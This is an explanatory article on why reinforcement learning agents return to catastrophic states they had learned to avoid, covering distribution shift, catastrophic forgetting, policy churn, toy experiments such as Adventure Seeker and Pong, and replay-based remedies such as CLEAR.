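# Avoiding catastrophic states when a reinforcement learning agent's input distribution shifts

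## What is a catastrophic state, and what shifts when a learning agent is deployed?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns, largely by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. Some errors lead to a *catastrophic state*, one so harmful that an acceptable agent should enter it rarely or never. Designers want the agent to avoid such a state once it has encountered it in training or has examples of it to learn from. The agent may fail to do so when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from, either because its own behavior has changed or because its surroundings have. Most experiments on the problem take place in video games and small artificial worlds, where disasters do no real harm.

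### A delivery robot near a staircase

A robot carries parcels around one floor of an office building, where one corridor ends at a staircase going down. The robot is the *agent* and the building is the *environment*. The environment's *state* at each time step consists of where the robot is, which way it faces, and whether it holds a parcel. The robot takes an *action* (forward, turn, stop), the environment moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is +10 for a delivery, −100 for a fall down the stairs, and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

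Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state from the *observation*, the signal the agent receives. The robot's camera image is an observation, and two different stretches of corridor may look identical in it. Much of the theory assumes that the observation fully reveals the state. The problem is then a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which gives later rewards less weight.

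The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with a correct Q-function could simply pick the action with the highest value every time. Q-learning is a way of getting there from experience. After each step the agent adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

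The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the episode (one run of the task), the term with γ is zero. The agent usually explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0, the robot's first fall lowers the value of "forward" at the top step from 0 to −50. Turning back is still valued at 0, so the robot now prefers it. Only random actions send the robot over again, and each fall moves the estimate closer to −100. The value of rolling on to the top step from the cell before it barely changes. Its target is 0.9 times the value of the *best* action at the top step, which is to turn back, so none of the −100 reaches the earlier cell. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite of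 grid-based test worlds, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) note that algorithms of this kind learn the best policy assuming that the agent can follow it. A robot that sometimes acts at random cannot, so the top step is more dangerous for it than its Q-values suggest.

In a small world the Q-values fit in a table, and an entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state again. There are far too many possible camera images for a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimated values from the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and its target. The network generalises, so a fall at one staircase also lowers the estimates for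 similar images. But because all states share the same weights, further training on corridors can gradually erase what the network had learned about stairs.

Mnih's team also gave the agent a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions from which each update draws a random sample. The agent can then learn from each transition many times, and random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions. The buffer also averages the training data over many earlier versions of the policy. Its capacity is finite, and new transitions overwrite old ones regardless of importance. One agent that Leike and colleagues tested kept the latest 10,000 transitions during training runs of a million steps.

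### Three definitions of catastrophe

Almost anyone would call a fall down the stairs a catastrophe, but researchers differ on where to draw the line. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) define catastrophic states as those that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy would visit rarely or never. In their Atari experiments, they count every lost life as a catastrophe.

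In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an *action* catastrophic if a human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day of training. They deliberately leave the criterion to the overseer. A car that is learning to drive may go slowly, which is only suboptimal, but it must not hit a pedestrian. Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so they had to choose what to count as catastrophic in each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers; in Road Runner, the player must not die on the first level.

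*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including small-scale cases such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Because such harm can't be undone, the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs rather than their sum. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a high average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

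The definitions can classify the same state differently. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone is a catastrophe under the overseer's rule, but it does no irreparable harm because the paddle can move up again. The definition by optimal policy depends on the reward function. If the robot's reward omits the vase in the corridor, the optimal policy may well run through the vase, and only a person who knows what the designers wanted would list the broken vase as a catastrophe. The overseer's rule avoids that problem but requires an overseer who recognises every bad action in time.

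All three separate catastrophe from ordinary failure. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) draws this distinction explicitly in a 5-by-5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. Stepping on lava is unacceptable, while running out of time after fifty steps is an acceptable failure. A single success rate would not distinguish between the two.

### Danger states, traps and the last chance to turn back

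A *danger state* is one from which a catastrophic state can follow within a few steps. Lipton and colleagues define the distance from one state to another as the length of the shortest sequence of transitions between them, and count every state fewer than a fixed number k of steps from a catastrophe as a danger state. The definition is useful because physical environments don't jump from any state to any other; in their example, a parked car is not underwater a second later. They also assume that an optimal policy rarely visits danger states. For the delivery robot, these are the last few cells of floor before the stairs. The assumption fails if somebody with a desk right beside the staircase orders parcels, because the robot must then enter danger states to deliver them.

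A *trap* is a state, or set of states, from which the agent cannot recover, whatever it does. *TW-CRL* (2025), a method for learning a reward function, defines a trap formally as a set of states that contains no goal and in which every action leads, with probability 1, to another state in the set. Its example is a robot that pushes an object off a table and can no longer finish the task. Such environments often give no negative reward for the mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, and action b leads to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever.

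Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an *ergodic* environment, in which a suitable policy can reach every state from every other. This assumption rules out traps, since every mistake is recoverable. Training in episodes has a similar effect. In one of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, a robot that is not waterproof breaks if it enters the water, but the episode then ends and the next one starts with an intact robot.

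So a trap can be a mere nuisance, like the object on the floor. The catastrophes in most experiments are not traps, since an agent that loses a life in Atari gets to play again. These experiments therefore can't establish that an agent that becomes careful after losing a hundred lives would survive in an environment where the first loss is final.

Catastrophes also differ in how late the agent can still avert them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. For example, the Pong paddle can always move up when it reaches the edge of the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Their experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, for which an overseer needs to recognize that something bad is about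 to happen but doesn't need to be good at the game. A fall down the staircase is locally avoidable at walking pace, but a heavy robot moving at speed can't brake in time once it is close to the edge.

### Two kinds of shift

A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often it visits each state. This also determines what data the agent learns from, so the data change when the policy does. In the simplest case, which Mnih and colleagues describe, samples from the left-hand side dominate training while moving left looks best, and samples from the right-hand side dominate once moving right looks best. A change in the data caused by the agent's own policy is a *self-induced shift*. For example, once the delivery robot has learned to avoid the staircase, its recent experience no longer includes the staircase, even though the building hasn't changed.

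An *environment shift* has a cause outside the policy. For example, the firm moves the robot to another building, or contractors open a stairwell in a corridor that used to be safe.

The literature uses the term "distributional shift" inconsistently. Researchers who train agents on fixed datasets use it when a learned policy reaches states that the dataset covers poorly, even if the environment has not changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction. Their definition excludes changes in the data that arise only from the agent's own learning, as well as obstacles that move at every step under a fixed rule. This works well for classifying environments, but a study of catastrophe also needs to cover shifts caused by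 the agent's learning, because an agent can return to dangerous states after either kind.

The taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues is useful for environment shifts because it requires users to state what changed. Four of its components belong to the environment. To illustrate them, Wibowo and colleagues used a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, and changed a single component after episode 250 of 400 while the agents kept learning. The last column of the table applies each change to the delivery robot.

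| Component | Before the change | After the change | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side | A new charging dock near the stairs |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step | Polished floors on which the wheels slip |
| Reward | Obstacle −10, target +10, each move −0.0001 | Obstacle −1, target +1, each move −0.1 | A new scoring rule that favours speed |
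| Observation | Field of view centred on the agent | Field of view offset by one cell along both axes | A camera knocked askew |

Before the reward change, the penalty for hitting an obstacle equaled the penalty for 100,000 moves. Afterwards it equals the penalty for only ten, so a detour that used to be well worth making may no longer be. Wibowo's group lists a fifth component, the implementation of the policy, which is part of the agent. It can change, for example, when engineers move a network to cheaper hardware and the Q-values are rounded before the agent compares them.

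In this taxonomy, a layout fixed at the start of an episode, including the position of hazards, is part of the initial state. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The laws of motion are the same and the lava is just as deadly, so this is an initial-state shift even if the agent starts in the same cell as before. The relocated staircase is also an initial-state shift.

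An environment shift doesn't always show in the agent's inputs, either. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees correctly. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored, so "left" still appears in 70% of the first images. A monitor that compared only those images with the training images would not detect the change. The error would appear only when the agent moved and the image moved in the wrong direction.

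### Learning agents, frozen agents and two ways to fail

The input distribution may shift between training and deployment, during deployment, or both. The effect on the agent depends on whether it is still learning. Some agents keep updating their weights after deployment. Others have *frozen* weights, meaning that the designers stop training the network before they deploy it. An intermediate kind has frozen weights but adapts its behaviour through a memory of recent events. Wibowo and colleagues cite RL², an agent trained on small mazes that uses what it finds in one attempt at a new maze to guide its next attempt.

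A learning agent can *forget a known danger*. Once it learns to avoid stairs, its data no longer include them, and continued training can erode the estimates that kept it away. This can happen without any shift in the environment. Freezing the weights preserves what they encode, but a lesson that an adaptive agent holds only in memory lasts only as long as that memory.

The other failure is *not recognising a known danger in new surroundings*. The robot learned about a concrete staircase with a yellow edge and now meets one of dark glass. It may retain what it learned about stairs but fail to apply it to what it sees. This can happen to both learning and frozen agents. A learning agent may correct itself after the first fall, if it survives, while a frozen agent with no memory of the fall will take the same risk whenever it returns to the same place. Plaut and colleagues argue that training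 in a closed laboratory does not remove the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in the world that its training did not contain.

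## Why does an agent return to a danger it has already learned to avoid?

An agent can forget a danger it has learned to avoid, run into it, learn to avoid it again, and then forget it again. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an early version of their 2018 paper, named this problem after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

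### The cycle

For the delivery robot, the cycle runs like this:

1. The robot falls down the stairs several times. The falls enter its replay buffer, and the estimated value of "forward" at the top step drops towards −100.
2. The robot starts turning back at the top step. Nobody there orders parcels, so it soon has little reason to enter that corridor at all.
3. New transitions come from desks, lifts and ordinary corridors. The falls make up a shrinking share of the buffer, until newer transitions overwrite them.
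4. Training on the new data changes the network's weights. This also changes the estimate for the top step, although the robot has learned nothing new about stairs.
5. At some point "forward" has the highest estimate at the top step again. The next time the robot comes that way, it falls, and the cycle starts over.

Step 4 is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it had learned when it trains on data that no longer include it. "Catastrophic" describes the forgetting, not the harm, so the term also applies to a network that forgets how to read parcel labels.

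Lipton and colleagues describe the cycle in terms of data distributions. An agent trained on a data distribution D learns a safe policy, but that policy generates a different distribution, D′. Training on D′ then produces a policy that runs into avoidable catastrophes again.

A bound from Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, shows why the agent's own training gives no warning of this. Let π be the current policy, π′ the next one, and V(s₀) the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from the starting state. Then

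V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≥ (A − ε) / (1 − γ)

where A is the improvement that the current value estimates predict, and ε is the average error of those estimates over the states and actions that the *next* policy will visit. Training can only reduce the error on states in the data, and those come from the current policy or earlier ones. The robot's estimates may be perfect in every corridor it uses and wrong by 100 at the top step. That error costs nothing until an update produces a policy that goes there.

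### Why a table remembers and a network forgets

If the robot had kept its Q-values in a table, the entry for "forward" at the top step would still be about −100 even after years away from the stairs. Lipton and colleagues point out that agents that use tables don't suffer from the curse.

The difference comes down to how an update at one state affects the estimate at another. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the word *churn* for changes in a network's output on inputs that were not in the training batch. Suppose the agent updates its estimate for action a in state s, where the estimate is off by δ. To a first approximation, the estimate for another pair (s̄, ā) then changes by

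α · δ · [ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a) ]

The gradient ∇Q(s, a) is a list of numbers that measure how strongly the estimate responds to each weight. The bracket multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In a table, every estimate has its own weight, so the lists for two different estimates have no nonzero entries in the same position, and the bracket is zero. In a network, most pairs of inputs share many weights, so the bracket is rarely zero.

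A made-up example shows how far an estimate can move. Suppose the robot detects twenty visual features and estimates the value of "forward" by adding up one weight for each feature in view. The view from the top step has all twenty, and an ordinary corridor has all except the dark line at the edge of the stairs. All weights start at 0. Repeated falls push all twenty down equally, until each is −5 and the estimate for the top step is −100. The estimate for an ordinary corridor is now −95, which is far too low, because "forward" in a corridor leads to deliveries and is worth, say, +9. Training in corridors therefore raises the nineteen shared weights until they add up to +9. The weight for the dark line is still −5, so the estimate for the top step is now +4. If the robot's estimate for turning back is lower than that, it goes forward and falls.

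Shared weights are only part of the explanation. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as a loss of self-consistency, meaning that a learner forgets if training on samples of its own predictions changes those predictions on average. They prove that a learner that updates by exact Bayesian inference never forgets in this sense, even though its parameters change all the time. In the example above, such a learner would retain the constraint that the twenty weights add up to −100. On learning that nineteen of them add up to +9, it would set the last one to −109. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, stores only the current weights, not which combinations of them earlier evidence had settled. Exact Bayesian inference takes far too much computation for large networks.

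### How often an old catastrophe comes up in training

We can calculate how long a replay buffer can hold off this forgetting. Saunders and colleagues trained their DQN agent with a buffer of one million transitions and batches of 32, which is a common configuration. If 100 of the transitions in such a buffer are catastrophic, about one batch in 312 will include a catastrophe.

If the agent makes one update for every four steps, it makes 250,000 updates in the time it takes to replace the whole buffer. During those updates, it samples each catastrophic transition about eight times, and it can't sample the transition again once newer ones overwrite it.

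A designer could instead keep every transition. After 100 million steps, the same 100 transitions would be one in a million of those stored, and about one batch in 31,000 would include any of them. Lipton and colleagues point out that the storage method only changes how soon states the agent no longer visits become a vanishing fraction of its training data. This happens whether the agent learns from each experience as it arrives, from a window of recent ones, or from a uniform sample of its whole history.

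An agent's preferred actions can change a lot between two of these reminders. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update of DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, changed the action with the highest estimated value in about 9% of states, averaged over 15 Atari games. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

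A parking experiment illustrates this dilution. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars practised perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then switched to diagonal parking at 25 degrees. An agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh data, got drastically worse at perpendicular parking after the switch. SAC, which uses a replay buffer, maintained its performance for much longer because it was in effect still practising both tasks. It began to lose the first task only around step 1.25 million, as the old samples ran out. Reversing the order of the tasks produced a similar pattern.

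The experimenters changed the task in that case, but dilution also happens within a single task. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes agents that first learned from human demonstrations and then practised on their own. They reached the later sub-tasks less often than the early ones, so most updates came from the early ones and overwrote what the agents had learned from the demonstrations about the later ones. The agents became better at the beginning of the task and significantly worse at the end, where the rewards were largest. They lost a skill rather than an aversion, but updates can overwrite an aversion in the same way.

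### Why a larger penalty does not break the cycle

Increasing the penalty from −100 to −10,000 would not stop it from fading, because the penalty enters the calculation only when a batch contains a fall. The penalty determines how low the estimate starts, but it has no further influence once the batches no longer contain falls.

A larger penalty delays the agent's return because its estimate starts lower. In the twenty-feature example, a penalty of 1,000 would leave the weight for the dark line at −50 and the estimate for the top step at −41, which is enough to keep the robot away as long as nothing else changes that weight. But doormats and shadows also put dark lines on the floor, and every harmless one raises the weight again. If these updates remove 1% of the remaining aversion per thousand updates, an estimate of −100 takes about 458,000 updates to shrink to −1, and an estimate of −1,000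 takes about 687,000, so making the penalty ten times as large delays the return by only about 50% more.

Training software sometimes limits how large a penalty can be. The software for the Space Invaders agent of Saunders and colleagues clipped every reward to +1 or −1, a common way to keep DQN stable, so the penalty for a single catastrophe could not exceed the points the agent might collect over an episode.

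### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues built a deliberately awkward toy problem to show the curse in isolation. In *Adventure Seeker*, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is a single number, the player's position s between 0 and 1. Each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75, and the player can only step left or right:

s′ = s ± 0.01 + η

where η is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The reward at each step equals s, so standing higher pays more. A player who goes past 1 or below 0 falls off, which ends the episode.

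The noise is as large as the step itself, so the player can't control its position exactly. At 0.97, a step to the right leads to 0.98 on average, and the player falls if the noise exceeds 0.02, or two standard deviations. That happens about 2.3% of the time. After a step to the left, the noise would have to exceed 0.04. The risk changes quickly over the last few hundredths:

| Position | Chance that a step right is fatal | Chance that a step left is fatal |
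|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.97 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 2.3% |

The solution is to pick a threshold somewhat below the edge, then move right when below it and left when above it. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, hovering around 0.9 forever gives a discounted return of about 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. Stepping right instead of left at 0.97 puts the player 0.02 higher on the next step, but it also carries a 2.3% chance of losing roughly 90. That is an expected loss of about 2, roughly a hundred times the gain on the next step.

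The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued, it alternated between a sensible threshold and a policy of stepping right from every position. Over several runs, every network settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per step, which further training did not reduce.

The shape of the reward probably explains why the agent strayed in that direction. Apart from random exploration, a player with a threshold at 0.90 spends at most a few steps in a million above 0.97, so a good policy produces almost no data about the edge. In the range the player does visit, the reward rises smoothly toward the edge. A network that fits this rise, and has lost the few examples of the sudden drop at the end, will tend to predict that the reward keeps rising up to 1.

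The player also can't detect the danger from the reward it collects along the way. Starting from 0.5, a player who always steps right collects about 37 points in the roughly 50 steps before it goes over the edge. A player who stops at 0.90 collects about the same number in that time, so the two policies differ only in what happens afterwards.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that less artificial tasks have the same structure. A robot barber rewarded for a closer shave has an incentive to press the blade harder and at a steeper angle, up to the point where it cuts the customer. A car rewarded for going faster is in a similar position.

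### Cart-Pole

An agent can return to a danger even when the reward doesn't increase towards it. In Cart-Pole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and a perfect policy never drops the pole. The agent observes the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Every step with the pole up and the cart on the screen earns a reward of 1, so the agent gains no extra reward by going near the danger.

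The ordinary DQN again converged to a constant rate of catastrophes, typically accumulating 4,000 to 5,000. Lipton and colleagues count four ways to fail, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the screen. This may make the problem harder, since the agent may gather very little data about the left-hand end while it relearns what to do at the right.

Besides forgetting, generally unstable learning or random exploration could make an agent keep returning to a danger it has learned to avoid. Telling these causes apart requires varying each one separately.

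### The Pong experiment

Saunders and colleagues encountered the problem while testing a simpler alternative to their human intervention scheme. In this baseline, a human at first blocked every catastrophic action. After that, nothing blocked the agent, but it received a penalty for each catastrophe. The penalty exceeded the agents' best score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile.

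Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. Penalised agents caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any game. In Road Runner, the penalised agent got stuck at random times with a policy that made it die quickly.

To find out why, researchers examined an agent that had already mastered Pong. Its algorithm, A3C, samples each action from probabilities output by its network, rather than choosing the action with the highest Q-value. It updates its weights every 20 steps from the latest experience, then discards that experience instead of storing it in a replay buffer. A learned blocker stopped the paddle from entering a forbidden zone and penalised each attempt, so the researchers could count how often the agent *tried* to cause a catastrophe.

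The experiments varied whether the agent continued to learn (a learning rate of 10⁻⁴) or stopped (a learning rate of 0), and whether it sampled its actions according to their probabilities (a stochastic policy) or always took the most probable action (a deterministic policy).

| Learning rate | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.004 |
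| 10⁻⁴ | Deterministic | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| 0 | Stochastic | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0 | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |

When learning was turned off, the ordinary stochastic agent's rate of attempted catastrophes fell from about one in 83 episodes to about one in 333, and the deterministic agent's fell from one in 13 to none. The evidence is stronger for the deterministic agent, where the difference is more than four times its standard error. For the stochastic agent, it is only a little more than twice.

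Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered the game, this probability still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, which is the difference between practically never taking the action and taking it almost one time in three.

An agent doesn't learn anything about an action that it takes once in a billion opportunities. The rise in probability to 0.3 must therefore have been a side effect of learning about other things, not a response to evidence that the action had become safe.

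### Other explanations

A stochastic policy can return to a danger by chance, because it occasionally picks an action to which it assigns a very low probability. In Pong, the agent that had stopped learning still made 0.003 attempts per episode. If chance caused attempts at the same rate in the learning agent, it accounts for about a quarter of that agent's attempts. Chance can't be the main cause, because removing the randomness while learning continued made the problem more than six times worse.

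The cycle offers a plausible explanation for that increase. As the probability of the fatal action slowly rises, a stochastic agent will try the action while its probability is still a few percent, and the resulting penalty lowers that probability again. A deterministic agent doesn't try the action until it has become the most probable one, and then takes it every time until enough penalties have accumulated to change its ranking.

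The agents in the DQN experiments occasionally take a random exploratory step. In Adventure Seeker, a single random step to the right is harmless at position 0.90, but Lipton and colleagues saw the whole policy change to "always right". An agent would also keep trying different actions with random exploration switched off. Schaul and colleagues set the rate of random actions to zero after the first 2% of training, and DoubleDQN still learned many Atari games well, because its preferred actions changed so often that it kept seeing varied situations.

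The agent probably didn't return to the danger in Pong because the penalty was too small. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win, and it was the same whether or not the agent was learning. A penalty too small to deter the agent should have produced a steady rate of attempts in both conditions, but there were none with learning off and no randomness.

The A3C agent's training objective included a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration. This bonus may have contributed to the later part of a rise in a fatal action's probability, but it is unlikely to have started one. It raises the probability of neglected actions, including fatal ones, and has no effect once learning stops, so it would fit the table even if the agent had forgotten nothing. But the push is roughly proportional to the action's current probability, so at 10⁻⁹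 it is negligible.

The Pong experiment can't rule out **unstable learning**, with or without missing data, as an alternative to forgetting. Setting the learning rate to zero stops forgetting, but it also stops every other effect of continued updates. It also freezes the network at one moment, and a network frozen while the fatal action was at 0.3 would have looked much worse.

Schaul and colleagues tested whether a changing stream of data makes preferences so unstable. They trained agents normally for 50 million frames, then trained them only on data from one fixed, competent policy. The preferred actions kept changing at a similar rate. Replacing the moving targets of Q-learning with the actual returns also made little difference, but replacing the deep network with a linear function made a large one. Late in training on Pong, when the policy was arguably optimal, about 5% of preferred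 actions still changed with every update.

The loss of old data therefore doesn't fully explain why an agent forgets a danger. The actions that a deep network ranks highest change constantly during training, even when the data stay much the same. Most of these changes are harmless because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. When a change is harmful, the agent usually acts on it, gets a poor result and corrects itself. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work by Georg Ostrovski and colleagues that removed this correction. A copy of a good agent kept training on data collected by the original, without ever acting on what it had learned, and its performance became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

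An agent returns to a danger it has learned to avoid because its estimates drift (churn) and it lacks the data to correct them. Near a catastrophe, it discovers the error only by entering the catastrophic state. Either problem would be tolerable without the other. How much each contributes matters for the choice of remedy. If missing data were the only cause, storing old catastrophes and replaying them often enough should solve the problem.

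### How far the results apply to newer agents

The experiments by Lipton's and Saunders's groups date from 2016 and 2017 and used small networks. The Pong agent's input was 42 by 42 grey pixels. The failure rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often any other agent would fail. But the mechanism requires only a network that shares weights between situations, continued training, and a policy that influences its own training data. Current agents that learn after deployment usually meet all three conditions.

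Tang and Berseth found that churn also affects more recent algorithms, including PPO and *actor-critic* methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to judge them. In these methods, a change in one network distorts the next update of the other, and the errors can build up.

PPO limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but not tightly enough to rule out a sudden return to danger. Sandhu and Parr calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing steady improvement would require the policy to change by less than a quarter of one percent per update. They cite measurements in which PPO's typical updates were at least twenty times too large for that. In their own test, which involved no catastrophe, PPO learned to navigate four connected rooms but began to forget after about 80 rounds of training. The agent's value estimates were too high in the areas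 it rarely visited, and its policy there got worse. Further updates then steered it away from those areas, so, as with a danger it has learned to avoid, it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates.

Using a larger network is not an obvious fix, since Schaul and colleagues found more churn in networks with more or wider layers. The choice of algorithm seems to matter. Churn declined late in training in R2D2, a more elaborate agent that they also tested, but not in DoubleDQN.

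Engineers who tune an agent to learn quickly may also be tuning it to forget, so they probably won't remove the problem by accident. In experiments on a simple regression task, Sanati and colleagues found that networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting. Too little slowed their adaptation to new data, and too much made learning unstable. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent with neither churn nor random actions often stopped making progress.

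Training an agent explicitly for safety doesn't necessarily help it remember what it has learned. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared several algorithms in environments that changed over time. Agents trained with three methods designed to keep safety violations below a limit committed fewer violations than agents trained with plain PPO, but they also forgot more.

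## Is it enough to make the agent remember its past experience?

Researchers have two general remedies for forgetting. *Replay* keeps old experience and continues to train the network on it. *Weight protection* penalizes changes to the weights that mattered for earlier behaviour. Most tests of either remedy involve skills, such as playing an earlier Atari game. An aversion is harder to preserve in one respect, because an agent that has learned to avoid stairs has few recent examples of them, while an agent that has just mastered a game has plenty of recent examples of playing it well.

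### Choosing what to keep

A larger replay buffer postpones forgetting, as it did for the SAC agent in the parking study, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That agent's buffer held a million steps, and old steps still made up a quarter of it when the agent's skill at perpendicular parking began to fade. Catastrophes always make up a far smaller share of the buffer than that.

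The networks were large enough to learn all four parking tasks at once. When the task was picked at random for each episode, every agent did about as well as when it trained on one task alone. Even with a learned model of the environment to practise in, the agent Drama forgot as quickly as PPO.

A designer with limited memory can also be more selective about what to store. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car on five kinds of road intersection in turn, with 10,000 experiences of each. With a buffer of the latest 1,000 experiences, the car forgot the earlier intersections. They then added a long-term store and compared four rules for filling it:

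- **Surprise:** keep the experiences that the network predicted worst.
- **Reward:** keep those followed by the largest gains or losses.
- **Random sample:** give every experience so far the same chance of staying.
- **Coverage:** keep as varied a set of states as possible, by discarding experiences that have many close neighbours in the store.

The car still forgot under the surprise and reward rules, which is a problem because one might choose these rules to remember catastrophes. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising experiences represent what the network has not yet learned, so replaying them is a poor way to preserve its existing knowledge. The reward rule leaves out the ordinary steps that led up to a large gain or loss.

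The random sample worked best overall, but it is a poor way to keep examples of rare disasters. If 100 out of 100 million transitions are falls, a random sample of one million contains one fall on average, and about 37% of the time it contains none. The coverage rule looks more promising for rare events. In one test, the car had 2,000 experiences of right turns followed by 25,000 of a six-lane crossing, and the coverage rule preserved more of its skill at right turns. Isele and Cosgun expect the rule to favour rare failure states too. Their results don't show whether it prevents disasters, because they counted both collisions and timeouts as failures.

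Coverage also depends on what counts as a close neighbour. *Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that merges similar states and averages their rewards. It saved 40–80% of the memory on four simulated control tasks, with little loss of performance. Such merging could be dangerous near a catastrophe. In Adventure Seeker, position 0.99 is the most rewarding place on the hill, but nearby position 1.01 is a fatal fall.

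### CLEAR

CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay) adds a second safeguard to replay. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, normally made half of the training data new and drew the other half from a buffer. On the replayed half, they also penalised the network for departing from its own earlier behaviour. The buffer stores the probability μ(a | s) that the old policy gave to each action, and the penalty compares it with the current probability π(a | s):

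Σ μ(a | s) · log [ μ(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

The sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows when the current policy gives low probability to actions that were likely under the old one. A similar term keeps the value estimates close to their old values. CLEAR doesn't need information about when one task ends and another begins.

The main experiment cycled an agent through three tasks in a simulated 3D world. The scores below are rewards averaged over all of training.

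| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, tasks in turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the penalty | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

CLEAR recovered most of the performance the agent lost when it learned the tasks one after another. Most of the benefit came from replay, and the penalty added a little more. Shrinking the buffer from 450 million frames to 5 million only slightly increased forgetting over 900 million frames of training.

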